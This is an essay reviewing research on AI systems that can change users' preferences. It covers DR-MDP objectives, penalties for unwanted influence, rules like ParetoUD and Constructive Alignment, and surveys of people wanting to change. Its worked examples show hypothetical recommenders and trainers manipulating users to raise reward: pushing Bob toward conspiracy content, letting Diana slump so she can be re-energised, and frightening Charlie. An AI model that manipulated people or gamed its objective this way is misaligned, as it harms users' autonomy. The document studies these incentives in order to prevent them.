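Inaction is still worth 0. If M is 1,000, influencing Bob is also worth 0 with a horizon of 12 steps, but it is worth 100 with a horizon of 13, so the system does better by influencing him whenever the horizon is at least 13 steps. If M is 10,000, the horizon has to be at least 103 steps. With this larger M, if each step is a day, a system with a horizon of 100 days will leave Bob alone, but one with a horizon of 200 days will show him the content from the first day.

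A larger penalty lengthens the horizon needed for influence to increase total reward, but no finite penalty prevents this at every horizon. Bob incurs the penalty only once, while the gains continue for as long as he stays influenced. Original Bob might object just as strongly to every further day he spends as a conspiracy theorist, but real-time reward evaluates those days using the preferences of influenced Bob, who is happy.

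A theorem in the same paper gives a similar result for cases with two cognitive states in which the person can't go back once the system has influenced them. If the long-run average real-time reward can be higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. A finite one-off penalty M doesn't change a long-run average, so the conclusion still holds when we add it. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who can go back, but the same reasoning applies to him.

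Discounting can change the result. If the system values each step 10 per cent less than the one before, all the future exposures together are worth at most 900. That is less than the initial loss of 1,100, so the system never gains by influencing Bob. At a discount of 1 per cent, the future exposures can be worth as much as 9,900, so it can gain by influencing him. Bob's protection would therefore depend on the system's discount rate, even though his objection is the same in both cases.

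Making M infinite instead would protect Bob at every horizon, but taken literally, it would rule out any action with even a tiny chance of making him a conspiracy theorist, including showing him a history documentary. Kanwal and Tran's limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences are less extreme. Because these limits constrain the system's choices, no amount of later satisfaction can outweigh them.

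To set a finite penalty, researchers also have to ask people how large it should be, and the answers depend on how they ask. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that eliciting preferences partly creates them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Bob might put the penalty at 2,000 if someone asked how he would feel about being brainwashed, but at 500 if they asked about changing his mind on current affairs. The benefit of influencing him would then outweigh the penalty at 23 steps or more in the first case, and at eight or more in the second.

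### What the extra term can and cannot do

The new term is more useful when the system has several ways to bring about the same change. Suppose Bob would not mind reaching the same beliefs through open debate. The debate takes k steps, which he scores at 0, and he scores each later step at 100. Over H steps this is worth 100(H−k), while the covert route, with M at 1,000, is worth 100(H−12). If H is long enough for both routes to score higher than not influencing Bob, the system will choose debate as long as the debate takes fewer than 12 steps. Without the penalty, it would choose debate only if the debate took fewer than two. Bob's preference about means can therefore change which route the system chooses, but the system would still take the covert route if the debate took more than 12 steps.

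The means also matter because people change for reasons unrelated to the system. If original Bob penalised every route to becoming a conspiracy theorist, the system would lose 1,000 points when his brother talked him into it. It could avoid that loss by keeping the brother away. To avoid rewarding this, the penalty has to apply only to changes that the system causes, and somebody has to work out which those are.

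The strongest reason to add the term comes from a second example in the paper. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she does once they have energised her. Carroll and colleagues point out that her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would side with original Bob and with energised Diana, but an objective that depends only on the structure can't treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a DR-MDP may not identify the right behaviour, even if one exists.

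The transition term can give the system a reason to treat the two cases differently, based on Bob's and Diana's own attitudes toward changing. Original Bob dreads becoming the person the content would make him. Tired Diana may hate each nudge and still be glad to become someone who feels like exercising.

But a bonus for a welcome change can reward an AI for letting the change lapse so that it can bring it about again. In the paper, Diana scores a nudge at −100 when tired and at 100 when energised, and when energised she scores a step without a nudge at −100. Suppose that while tired she also places a value of 500 on becoming energised. The first nudge is then worth 400, and each later one is worth 100. If the trainer stops nudging her for a step, it loses 100 and she becomes tired again, but it can then energise her for another 400. Alternating in this way earns 300 every two steps, compared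 with 200 for steady nudging, so under real-time reward the trainer will keep letting her become tired in order to energise her again.

The loophole closes if Diana objects strongly enough to slumping, which with these numbers means scoring it below −100. But energised Diana scores the slump and tired Diana scores the recovery, and nothing guarantees that their scores together will remove the gain from the cycle.

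### When the two Bobs disagree about the change

So far, influenced Bob has had no view about how he became a conspiracy theorist. But g, like R, depends on the cognitive state of whoever is judging, and influenced Bob may well have a view of the change. Suppose he thinks the content showed him the truth and values the change at 1,000, while original Bob values it at −1,000. Over 13 steps, constant exposure is then worth −2,300 to original Bob and 2,300 to influenced Bob, compared with −1,300 and 1,300 without g.

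The case is still normatively ambiguous. Original Bob and influenced Bob still disagree about whether the system should show the content, and now they also disagree about whether it should make Bob into someone who wants the content. Adding a further term for preferences about changes in meta-preferences wouldn't settle the matter, because the two Bobs could assign it different values too.

The extra term sometimes removes the ambiguity. Influenced Bob might enjoy the content and still resent what the system did to him, much as a smoker can enjoy cigarettes and resent the advertising that got them started. Suppose he values the change at −2,000. Over 13 steps, constant exposure is worth 1,300 − 2,000 = −700 to him, so both Bobs prefer inaction. Over 21 steps, it is worth 100 to him and the ambiguity returns. Both Bobs think the change was bad in either case, but whether they agree on a policy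 depends on whether influenced Bob's resentment outweighs his enjoyment.

A system may not respect a person's preferences even when those preferences agree before and after influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced. Afterwards, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so they prefer inaction both times. Yet influencing them at every step but the last maximises real-time reward, because both scores are much higher in the influenced state.

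Adding meta-preferences to this example doesn't fix it. Suppose the person values the change at −100 both before and after it. Over eight steps, influencing them until the last step is worth −100 + 6 × 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing is worth 40. Influence still scores higher, although the person never prefers it or approves of the change. The problem here comes from how the objective combines the scores, so a fuller record of what the person wants won't solve it.

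Real-time reward assumes that scores from different times can be added up and that a point means the same thing in different cognitive states. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that avoids comparing points across cognitive states by allowing only policies that score at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function.

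A defender of real-time reward might reply that the numbers are wrong. If original Bob can't bear the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty should be large enough to outweigh any later enjoyment, and should grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets original Bob set his scores strategically, and influenced Bob can do the same. At 13 steps, original Bob can block the influence by raising M from 1,000 to 2,000. Influenced Bob can restore it by scoring each exposure at 176 instead of 100, since 12 × 176 is 2,112 and the initial loss is 2,100. Original Bob can then raise M again, and this can continue indefinitely. Limiting how high each could go would end the contest, but the limit would determine who won.

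### Making the cognitive state part of the world

Someone used to ordinary MDPs may suspect that the conflict comes from the choice of notation. Bob's outlook is a fact about the world, so we could include it in the state. We would replace s with the pair (s, θ) and use a single reward function for the combined state, which would leave no other reward function for it to conflict with.

Carroll and colleagues consider this in an appendix and argue that it doesn't help. The single reward function has to give one score to the step in which Bob goes from his original outlook to being a conspiracy theorist, so the modeller has to decide which of the two outlooks to score it by. Using Bob's outlook at the start of the step, the obvious choice, is real-time reward in different notation and has all the same problems. If the modeller makes no such choice, the combined model doesn't determine what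 the system should do.

The obvious choice also discards information. For Bob, the combined model needs only four scores:

- Original Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at 0.
- Influenced Bob scores exposure at 100 and inaction at 0.

The model uses the first pair only while Bob has his original outlook and the second pair only while he is a conspiracy theorist. On day ten, when Bob is happily watching the content, it gives the day a score of 100. It cannot represent original Bob's opinion of that day, which is −100. Yet many people would want a system to take into account what a person thinks beforehand about being happily manipulated later.

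Carroll and colleagues also prove that, for any objective U(ξ) in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. They construct it by including the whole history of the interaction in each state. Every step scores 0 except the last, which scores U(ξ), so each policy has the same expected total in both models. For real-time reward, adding only the current θ to each state is enough, because earlier cognitive states don't affect a step's score.

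The theorem shows that changing preferences don't require a new kind of optimisation. But the construction starts from U(ξ), so developers have to decide whose evaluations count before they can use it. Final reward and initial reward both produce valid MDPs, but with final reward it is optimal to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while with initial reward it is optimal to leave him alone if he starts with his original outlook.

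A similar result holds for artificial agents that select their own goals. *Subjective functions* (2025) models such an agent with a "meta-MDP", in which choosing a goal is itself an action, and notes that any meta-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Keeping the two levels separate is still useful because it makes it natural to alternate between choosing a goal and pursuing it. A DR-MDP, by contrast, keeps a person's reward functions separate because they may conflict.

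Recording θ in the state, or enough information to recover it, would at least let Carroll and colleagues' model express meta-preferences easily, as they note in a footnote. The move from s to s′ would then also show how the person's cognitive state had changed. If the state or the action also showed how that change was brought about, each R_θ could score the change directly and the separate term g would be unnecessary.

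This works only if we keep a separate reward function for each cognitive state. Original Bob and influenced Bob could then agree on the complete record of how he became a conspiracy theorist and still give the change opposite scores.

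## From a person's ranking of changes to a rule about permitted influence

Even if we knew how original Bob and influenced Bob ranked every possible change, we would still need a rule for which changes the AI system may cause, because a ranking only puts changes in order. The rule would have to specify whose ranking counts and how favourably a change must be ranked to be permitted.

Suppose original Bob would rather become a vegetarian than a conspiracy theorist, but would most like to stay as he is. A system that looked only for the best available change would push him toward vegetarianism. So a rule has to compare each influence with leaving the person alone. Here, a person in a given cognitive state favours an influence if they rank its outcome at least as high as what would happen without it.

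### Four rules and four cases

The simplest rules differ only in which of the person's cognitive states have to favour the influence.

- The before rule permits an influence if the person favours it in the state they are in before it begins.
- The after rule permits it if they favour it in the state it leaves them in.
- The both rule permits it if they favour it before and after.
- The every-state rule permits it if they would favour it in every cognitive state they could reach, including states that only some other policy of the system would produce.

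In the notation of a DR-MDP, let V_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π under the reward function R_θ, and let π₀ be inaction. A person in state θ favours π if V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π₀). The before rule requires this inequality to hold for the starting state, the after rule for the final state, and the every-state rule for every θ in Θ. If an influence could end in several different states, we must also choose how to apply the after rule, for example by requiring the inequality to hold for all of them.

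Two of the test cases are familiar. Bob's system would show him conspiracy content, which he rejects before being influenced and welcomes afterwards. Derek's assistant could motivate him to become a poet, his greatest ambition, but he would dislike the life once he had it.

The other two are invented. Amina wants to learn statistics, and an AI tutor offers her ten lessons. She scores each lesson at 1 beforehand and at 5 once she knows the subject. She scores taking no lessons at 0.

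Nadia's music service can change her favourite kind of music. When she loves folk, she ranks loving jazz first, folk second and techno third. When she loves jazz, she ranks techno first, jazz second and folk third. When she loves techno, she ranks folk first, techno second and jazz third. Following her first choice each time would therefore take her from folk to jazz to techno and back to folk. She starts with folk, and the service proposes to move her to jazz.

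| Influence | Before rule | After rule | Both rule | Every-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing Bob conspiracy content | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Encouraging Derek to be a poet | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Teaching Amina statistics | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits, unless she could reach a state that rejects it |
| Moving Nadia from folk to jazz | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

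The before rule has the same lock-in problem as initial reward, since it would let the system keep feeding the content to Bob if he were already a conspiracy theorist. The rule can also give people too much power over their own futures. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an early post on AI control, Stuart Armstrong lists as one puzzle of human preference that young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. If a 25-year-old's ranking permanently decided which influences were permitted, a system could never help her grow into the person she will probably become.

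The after rule avoids that problem but favors more thorough influence. If the content made Bob a conspiracy theorist who still resented how he became one, his resentment might be enough for the rule to forbid the content, but the rule would permit content that also removed his resentment.

Derek is a harder case for the after rule than Bob is. Carroll and colleagues label encouraging him as the wrong result, but they allow that readers may disagree with their labels, and there is a reasonable case for doing so here. Unlike original Bob, Derek had accepted a trade-off. He wanted to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy, so he had already taken his later unhappiness into account. The after rule still lets the unhappy poet he becomes overrule him.

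The both rule gives the answer many people would want for Bob and Amina. But it also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her off the couch, since tired Diana objects and her case has the same structure as Bob's. Adopting the rule means losing some changes that people would later have been grateful for.

Nadia's case shows a different weakness. She favours moving from folk to jazz, from jazz to techno, and from techno back to folk, in each case both before and after the move. If each move costs her £200 in records and concert tickets, she can approve of every one and end up loving folk again, £600 poorer. The before rule can prevent this if "before" means when she first signed up. She loved folk then and would have accepted jazz, but she ranked techno below both, so the service would have to stop at jazz. But fixing the judgment at that moment brings back the problem of the 25-year-old.

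### Requiring every reachable state to agree

Carroll and colleagues develop the every-state rule into an objective called ParetoUD. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reachable reward function. Inaction always qualifies because it ties with itself, so a system that meets only this condition could do nothing even when a better policy is available. ParetoUD therefore also requires Pareto efficiency, which a policy lacks if some other unambiguously desirable policy scores at least as well under every reward function and better under at least one.

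Suppose Amina's tutor has three lesson plans, all better than no lessons. The plans score 10/50, 12/50 and 8/60, where the first number is the score Amina gives now and the second is the score she gives once she has learned statistics. The 12/50 plan rules out the 10/50 plan because it scores higher now and no lower later. ParetoUD doesn't settle the choice between 12/50 and 8/60, so the tutor would still need some other way to decide.

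ParetoUD is attractive because it guarantees that no version of the person would have expected to do better without the system, by their own scores. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven other objectives, each of which can break this guarantee in some setting.

The drawback is that ParetoUD often permits only the default policy. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five examples, and in four of them, including those of Bob, Derek and Diana, ParetoUD selects the default of leaving the person alone or showing ordinary news. They suggest that if no other policy passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran think the objective would often recommend inaction in real settings too, and argue that alignment becomes trivial without some further account of which preference changes are good.

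The rule is strict largely because of how it defines "reachable". A state counts as reachable if any policy open to the system could produce it, even a policy the system would never follow. Suppose weeks of mindless drilling could leave Amina hating mathematics, so that she would score every lesson at −20, however well taught. By those standards, ten good lessons score −200, compared with 0 for no lessons, so the rule forbids the good lessons even if the system would never drill her that way.

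The rule tends to get stricter as systems get more persuasive, because each new state that a system could bring about is one more in which the person has to agree. Some people may welcome this, since a system that could turn anyone into anything probably should have less freedom, but the rule is a crude way to restrict such a system. The objection is one Amina would make in a state she will never be in, and the tutor cannot remove it by behaving well.

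One repair would be to count only the states that could occur under the proposed policy or under inaction. Amina's good lessons would then pass, and Bob's content would still fail because the original Bob rejects it. But for a single change with no intermediate stages, this is the same as the both rule. It would let Nadia's service move her to jazz and then propose techno.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In the fifth example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. His daily score then falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries about water and still misses his target. ParetoUD selects the policy of frightening him anyway, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. For a Charlie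 who worries about dehydration, the worry lowers the score equally whether he drinks one unit or two, so it doesn't affect his comparison.

Carroll and colleagues call the result hard to assess. Charlie would have grounds to reject it if his scores included a term for the change itself, like the g added to Bob's. He could then say that he wanted the water but objected to being frightened into drinking it.

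### Asking before a recommendation

Ashton and Franklin propose a version of the before rule in which the system asks the user. If a recommender could predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences, it could check that the user was comfortable with the change before showing the recommendation. They compare this with film classification, which warns people about a film's content in advance. The comparison is only partial, because the recommender would have to describe a recommendation's effect on the user, not just its content.

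Asking people for permission has an advantage over inferring it from their behaviour. Bob may click on conspiracy videos out of curiosity but refuse permission when a system tells him where they are likely to lead.

The proposal is hard to apply to changes that build up slowly. Suppose 400 videos together turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, each contributing one four-hundredth of the change. If the system asked him about each video separately, he might accept every shift because each is too small to refuse, even though he would reject the overall change, much as Nadia can accept every move in a circle. Most people would also stop reading the questions before the four-hundredth video. Asking Bob once about the whole path would make more sense, but the system would then need to predict his views hundreds of videos ahead.

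Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender tell users what preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals, the user can reject the inference, and the system can treat the recent viewing as an anomaly instead of a new preference. This would catch many mistakes. But a user who rejects the inference might mean "I don't like musicals" or "I do, and I wish I didn't". The recommender should handle these differently, because only the first user is correcting an error in its model. The second may or may not want help getting rid of the taste.

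A rule of consent only specifies when the system may act. Ashton and Franklin think it is also bad for a recommender to stop people from acquiring the preferences they want, because this could trap them in a state they would like to leave. A system that avoids influencing the man who wants to like mushrooms does nothing for him. To help him, the rule would also have to specify when the system ought to offer a welcome change.

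### Constructive Alignment and its five constraints

In Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran's proposal, the system tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints: inner coherence, reflective endorsement, bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment under uncertainty. Their model uses θ_t for a person's preferences at time t and a separate symbol for beliefs. Preferences come in layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values.

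Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. With τ for everything that happens from time 0 to time T, the constraint is

Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh.

D_coh is how much the layers disagree in the person's situation s_t, γ can make later conflict count for less, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. If each layer gives a probability of choosing each option, designers could compute D_coh as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

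Suppose Alice would choose fast food 80 per cent of the time if she followed her appetites and 20 per cent of the time if she followed her values. The divergence is about 0.28. With γ at 1, the conflict adds up to 8.3 over 30 days. If ε_coh is 5, Alice can be in conflict for at most 17 of those days. A system that leaves her alone will therefore break the constraint, even though it did nothing to cause the conflict. Kanwal and Tran describe ε_coh as the conflict a system may induce, but the formula counts conflict that was already there.

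The system can comply by helping Alice lose her taste for fast food, or by soothing her worries until her values also favour fast food 80 per cent of the time. Either way, the divergence falls to zero. Kanwal and Tran seem to have the first kind of change in mind, since in their example someone's long working hours undermine the family the income was meant to support, and that person should revise the goal to fit the commitment. But a symmetric measure of disagreement doesn't show which layer should change.

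Reflective endorsement requires that

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, judged by their final preferences, θ_T. It is high if they would then prefer some readily available alternative. This is the after rule with some tolerance for regret, and it gives the same results. Derek's dissatisfaction is high, while Bob's is low because the system has given him the preferences he uses to judge what happened.

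The result can also depend on when the person makes the final judgment. Someone who quits smoking with an app's help might regret it in the first week and be delighted after a year. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. That would help the smoker but not Bob, because once the content has changed him, influenced Bob makes every judgment for the rest of the period.

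Bounded influence is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on the person's approval. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline, and let

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

be the distance between the preferences we would expect at time t under each. The constraint requires the sum of Δ_t over the whole period to be at most B, and every single Δ_t to be at most δ_max. The baseline need not be inaction. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its effect with that of a human tutor.

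Oddly, the sum can penalise lasting learning more than a brief obsession. Suppose Amina's lessons raise her interest in statistics by one point on a ten-point scale, and it stays there. With B at 20, the system runs out of budget after 20 days, because the sum counts the same change again every day. A craze that raised her interest by five points for three days, then vanished, would use only 15.

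Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ_t is the person's whole distance from the baseline at time t. If δ_max is 3, the system may move someone three points overnight but may never move them four, however slowly. A limit on speed would compare each day's distance with the previous day's. Another problem is that Δ_t uses the person's expected position, so it would be zero if a feed were equally likely to push a political centrist five points left or right.

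The remaining constraints help more in the cases of Bob and Derek. Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in any belief that shapes a person's preferences not increase from one step to the next. It covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement. If the conspiracy content is false, this constraint blocks it even though Bob approves of it after being influenced. It wouldn't block a feed that changed Bob's loyalties using carefully selected truths, as long as his factual beliefs became no less accurate.

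Empowerment under uncertainty means the system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for it. In Derek's case, the system might encourage him to write for a year while keeping his job, which is better than either answer in the table.

Designers make the normative choices behind all five constraints, since they pick the baseline, the distance measures and the tolerances. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. A designer could let each user set B and δ_max, so that someone who wanted to change quickly could. The limits would then express the user's own meta-preferences, and bounded influence would become a form of the before rule.

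### What developers ask of their models

Companies that train general-purpose assistants face the same choices and publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announces guidance organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

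This standard concerns what people are able to do, so an influence doesn't pass just because the person ends up approving of it. If conspiracy content makes Bob worse at weighing evidence, it fails however much he enjoys it, while Amina's lessons pass. The standard is less helpful with Derek, who understands his situation and can choose equally well whether or not his assistant encourages him. His is the kind of case that would teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the document's new examples don't teach this because their answers are overdetermined.

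OpenAI, like Kanwal and Tran's designers, sets the outer limits. Newsroom America reports that the company writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. A user's meta-preferences can therefore guide the model only within limits that other people chose.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. It accepts firm rules when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. Influence on preferences arguably meets both conditions. Once a model has changed what a user approves of, the user may no longer complain, so the usual sign of a mistake can disappear. However, none of the rules in the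 table is good enough to follow rigidly.

A developer could compromise by permitting the influence that users would endorse on reflection. This improves on asking for approval on the spot, since Alice might accept soothing tonight and reject it after an hour's thought. But somebody still has to specify which version of the user reflects, because original Bob and influenced Bob could each think it over for a week and reach opposite answers. An endorsement test therefore needs one of the four rules, or a similar one, to determine where the reflection starts.

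### When a person's own preferences conflict

All of these rules assume that a person in a given state either favours an influence or doesn't, but someone's first-order and higher-order preferences can conflict at the same time. Suppose Owen loves football and faintly wishes he cared less about it. If his feed offers to wean him off the sport, it is unclear whether he favours the change.

Armstrong's early proposal for how an AI should work out what a person wants implies that the answer is yes. The AI starts with the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals and corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some higher level. Prejudice and worry are typical examples. Higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones, and for simplicity the series stops at the fourth order.

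Armstrong assumed strict priority for higher-order preferences, without arguing that they deserve it, because it wasn't clear how to weigh preferences against one another. He thought weighing them might be better, since a wish to stop procrastinating is good unless stopping reduces imagination too much. Even under strict priority, a third-order preference for imagination could overrule part of the wish to stop procrastinating.

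He uses dessert choices to illustrate the value of third-order preferences. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waitress adds that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like this, because they have a second-order preference that their choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third option they don't take.

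Suppose a dinner guest can choose between slices of cake weighing 150, 120 and 90 grams. To avoid looking greedy, she takes the 120-gram slice. If someone else had already taken the largest, she would have taken the 90-gram slice for the same reason. Her choice between 120 and 90 grams depends on a slice she never takes, so it conflicts with the second-order preference that Morgenbesser violated. But there is nothing wrong with her choice. Armstrong answers that she can have a third-order preference for following her first-order preference over the second-order one.

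With strict priority, this gives the right result in both dessert cases. The third-order preference protects the guest's manners. Nobody has a similar preference protecting Morgenbesser's whim, so consistency takes priority in his case. If the AI stopped at the second order, it would treat the guest's manners as a bias.

We could also deny that the guest's preferences conflict. Taking the largest slice is a different act from taking the same slice when a larger one is there, and she cares about the difference. On this view, we need to describe her options more precisely rather than add a third-order preference. This works for the cake example, but an AI would have to know which differences matter to people. Otherwise it could also count Morgenbesser's choices as consistent by treating "blueberry when cherry is available" as a separate dessert.

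The case also doesn't show that higher-order preferences should always override lower-order ones. Under strict priority, Owen's faint wish to care less about football would override his lifelong passion for it. Franklin and colleagues' warning about weak meta-preferences addresses this kind of result. Armstrong co-wrote their paper, so the warning is more a change in his own approach than an outside objection.

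In Armstrong's later work, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, and a weakly held one need not prevail. For example, suppose Owen's love of football has a weight of 10 and his interest in reading has a weight of 6. His faint wish lowers the weight of football by 10 per cent, to 9, so his feed should keep showing him matches. A wish strong enough to lower it by 60 per cent would bring football down to 4, and reading would outweigh it. Suppose he also suspects that this strong wish is snobbery, and this third-order preference halves its effect. Football then falls by only 30 per cent, to 7, and again outweighs reading.

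The AI has to work from the top down, calculating how much the third-order preference weakens the second before calculating how much the second weakens the first. This requires each higher-order preference to be only about lower ones, because if two preferences adjusted each other, the AI would have no place to start.

Weights can also settle the dessert cases without a third-order preference. If the guest's manners have a weight of 5, consistency a weight of 3 and Morgenbesser's whim a weight of 1, manners outweigh consistency at dinner and consistency outweighs the whim at the restaurant. A third-order preference matters when the weights alone would give an answer the person rejects. A guest passionate about consistency might give it a weight of 8 and still want it to give way to good manners.

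The choice between priority and weights changes what the earlier rules permit. Under the before rule, strict priority lets Owen's feed wean him off football, while weights forbid it as long as his wish is faint. Weights seem better here, but they require a common scale for how much he enjoys a match and how much he minds enjoying it. Jeffrey's theory provides such a scale in principle, because it ranks both as propositions. In practice someone has to estimate the numbers, and if the strong version of the wish lowered football's weight by 30 per cent instead of 60, the answer would change with no third-order preference involved.

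Owen may also have an opinion about how much his wishes about himself should count. He might think they express his better judgment and deserve extra weight, or he might find people who constantly supervise their own tastes tiresome and think these wishes should count for less.

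## What people want their preferences to become, and how this can be measured

Owen's feed can weigh his love of football against his wish to care less about it only after someone has measured both. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have asked people how they would like to change, observed them restricting their own behaviour, and built systems that take such wishes as input. Most of these studies measure something close to a preference about preferences, such as a wish for a different personality or for less screen time.

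In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner lists three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit. The smoker might accept a pill that stopped them smoking, or might have the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit. Or, if someone were training a powerful AI, the smoker might try to edit its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but no common essence. Measuring one may therefore reveal little about the others. Surveys record how people talk, experiments with self-imposed limits offer something like the pill, and a recommender that accepts corrections lets people edit its model of their preferences.

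### The traits people want to change

Most of the survey evidence concerns the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. In *Goals to change personality traits* (2014), Hudson and Roberts developed a questionnaire about wanting to change on these dimensions, and found across four studies that the vast majority of people did. Among their American participants, the share ranged from 87 per cent for agreeableness to 97 per cent for conscientiousness, according to Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues, in *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?*

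Baranski and colleagues warn that rating scales may overstate people's goals, because it takes little effort to tick a box saying that you would like to be more organised. They asked 13,278 students in 55 countries and Hong Kong whether they were currently trying to change an aspect of their personality, and had those who said yes describe it in their own words. About 60 per cent were trying to change something, ranging from 21 per cent in Kenya to 82 per cent in Thailand, with the United States at 49 per cent. The overall figure is lower than Hudson and Roberts's but doesn't contradict it, since trying to change demands more than wanting to. It is a better guide to how many people have a wish they would act on. The students' average age was 22, and older people may be more content with themselves.

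Among the students who described a goal, 30 per cent wanted more emotional stability, 20 per cent more conscientiousness, 16 per cent more extraversion and 14 per cent more agreeableness. Hardly any wanted more openness to experience or less of any of the five traits.

A personality trait isn't a preference, though. A student who is trying to procrastinate less may want to become someone who likes working, or may only want to finish an essay. More than half of the goals about conscientiousness concerned productivity and could be read either way. The surveys show that people readily form wishes about their own dispositions, but not how many of these are wishes to want different things.

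Wishes about moral character come closer to preferences about preferences, because becoming more compassionate partly means caring more about other people. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, then asked 958 people who knew them well the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after allowing for how much of each trait the person already had. According to London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, this is because people think they are already highly moral and expect other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals.

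People's wishes for moral change were also less closely related to their current traits than their wishes for other changes were. A system that followed people's meta-preferences would get many requests to make users calmer and more productive and fewer to make them kinder, and users who overrated their own honesty might never ask for help becoming more honest.

In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, researchers asked 1,818 participants across two studies to describe one change that would make them more moral. Participants mentioned compassion most often, and they spoke of doing more good more often than of doing less harm. Because everyone had to name a change, the answers show the direction of people's moral wishes but not how common or strong those wishes are.

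Some evidence suggests that wishes of this kind predict later change. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) describes two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted more of a trait tended to report increases in both the trait and the daily behaviour that goes with it. These were self-reports, so some participants may have started to describe themselves as the person they hoped to be. Baranski found less change, according to the University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?*, and concluded that desire alone is often not enough. She deliberately left her participants alone between the first and last rounds, whereas Hudson's team repeatedly assessed their participants' progress, which may itself have helped them change.

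### Limits on use and recommendations for the ideal self

In an experiment published as *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let American smartphone users set binding limits on their own screen time. Those who did so acted on a wish to use their phones less, rather than just reporting it in a survey. The researchers also paid some of the roughly 2,000 participants to cut back on social media for a few weeks. These people continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. By fitting an economic model to the results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

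If using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, someone who sets a limit may be trying to weaken the craving as well as use the app less. Researchers could test this by telling half of a study's participants, truthfully, that a month of limits tends to weaken the habit. If many more people in that half than in the other then set limits, that would be evidence that people want to change the craving too.

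*Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off* (Khambatta et al., 2023) compared a recommender tuned to each person's actual preferences with one tuned to the preferences that person would ideally have. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, the version tuned to ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users were more likely to feel better off and to think their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to use it again.

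This is the strongest evidence that a system can learn what people say they would ideally prefer and act on it to their satisfaction, but it is weaker evidence about whether their preferences change. A person can enjoy recommendations that suit their ideal self without coming closer to having that self's tastes. "Ideally I'd read more about science" may also be a first-order preference that the speaker has trouble acting on.

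### A simulated recommender that takes corrections

*What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis at Radboud University, deals with change more directly. It proposes "user-directed preference change", in which users tell a recommender how they want their preferences to develop. Its simulated users have both preferences and meta-preferences. The recommender picks content whose features match its estimate of what a user likes, and the user's corrective feedback shifts that estimate towards what the user wants to like. The simulation measures how far preferences move and whether they move in the direction users want.

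The thesis uses a simulation tool called *T-RECS* (2021), which represents each user's tastes and each item's features as vectors, or directions in space. Its built-in method for modelling changing tastes rotates a user's vector part of the way towards the vector of each item the user chooses. Researchers can also write their own rule for how tastes change.

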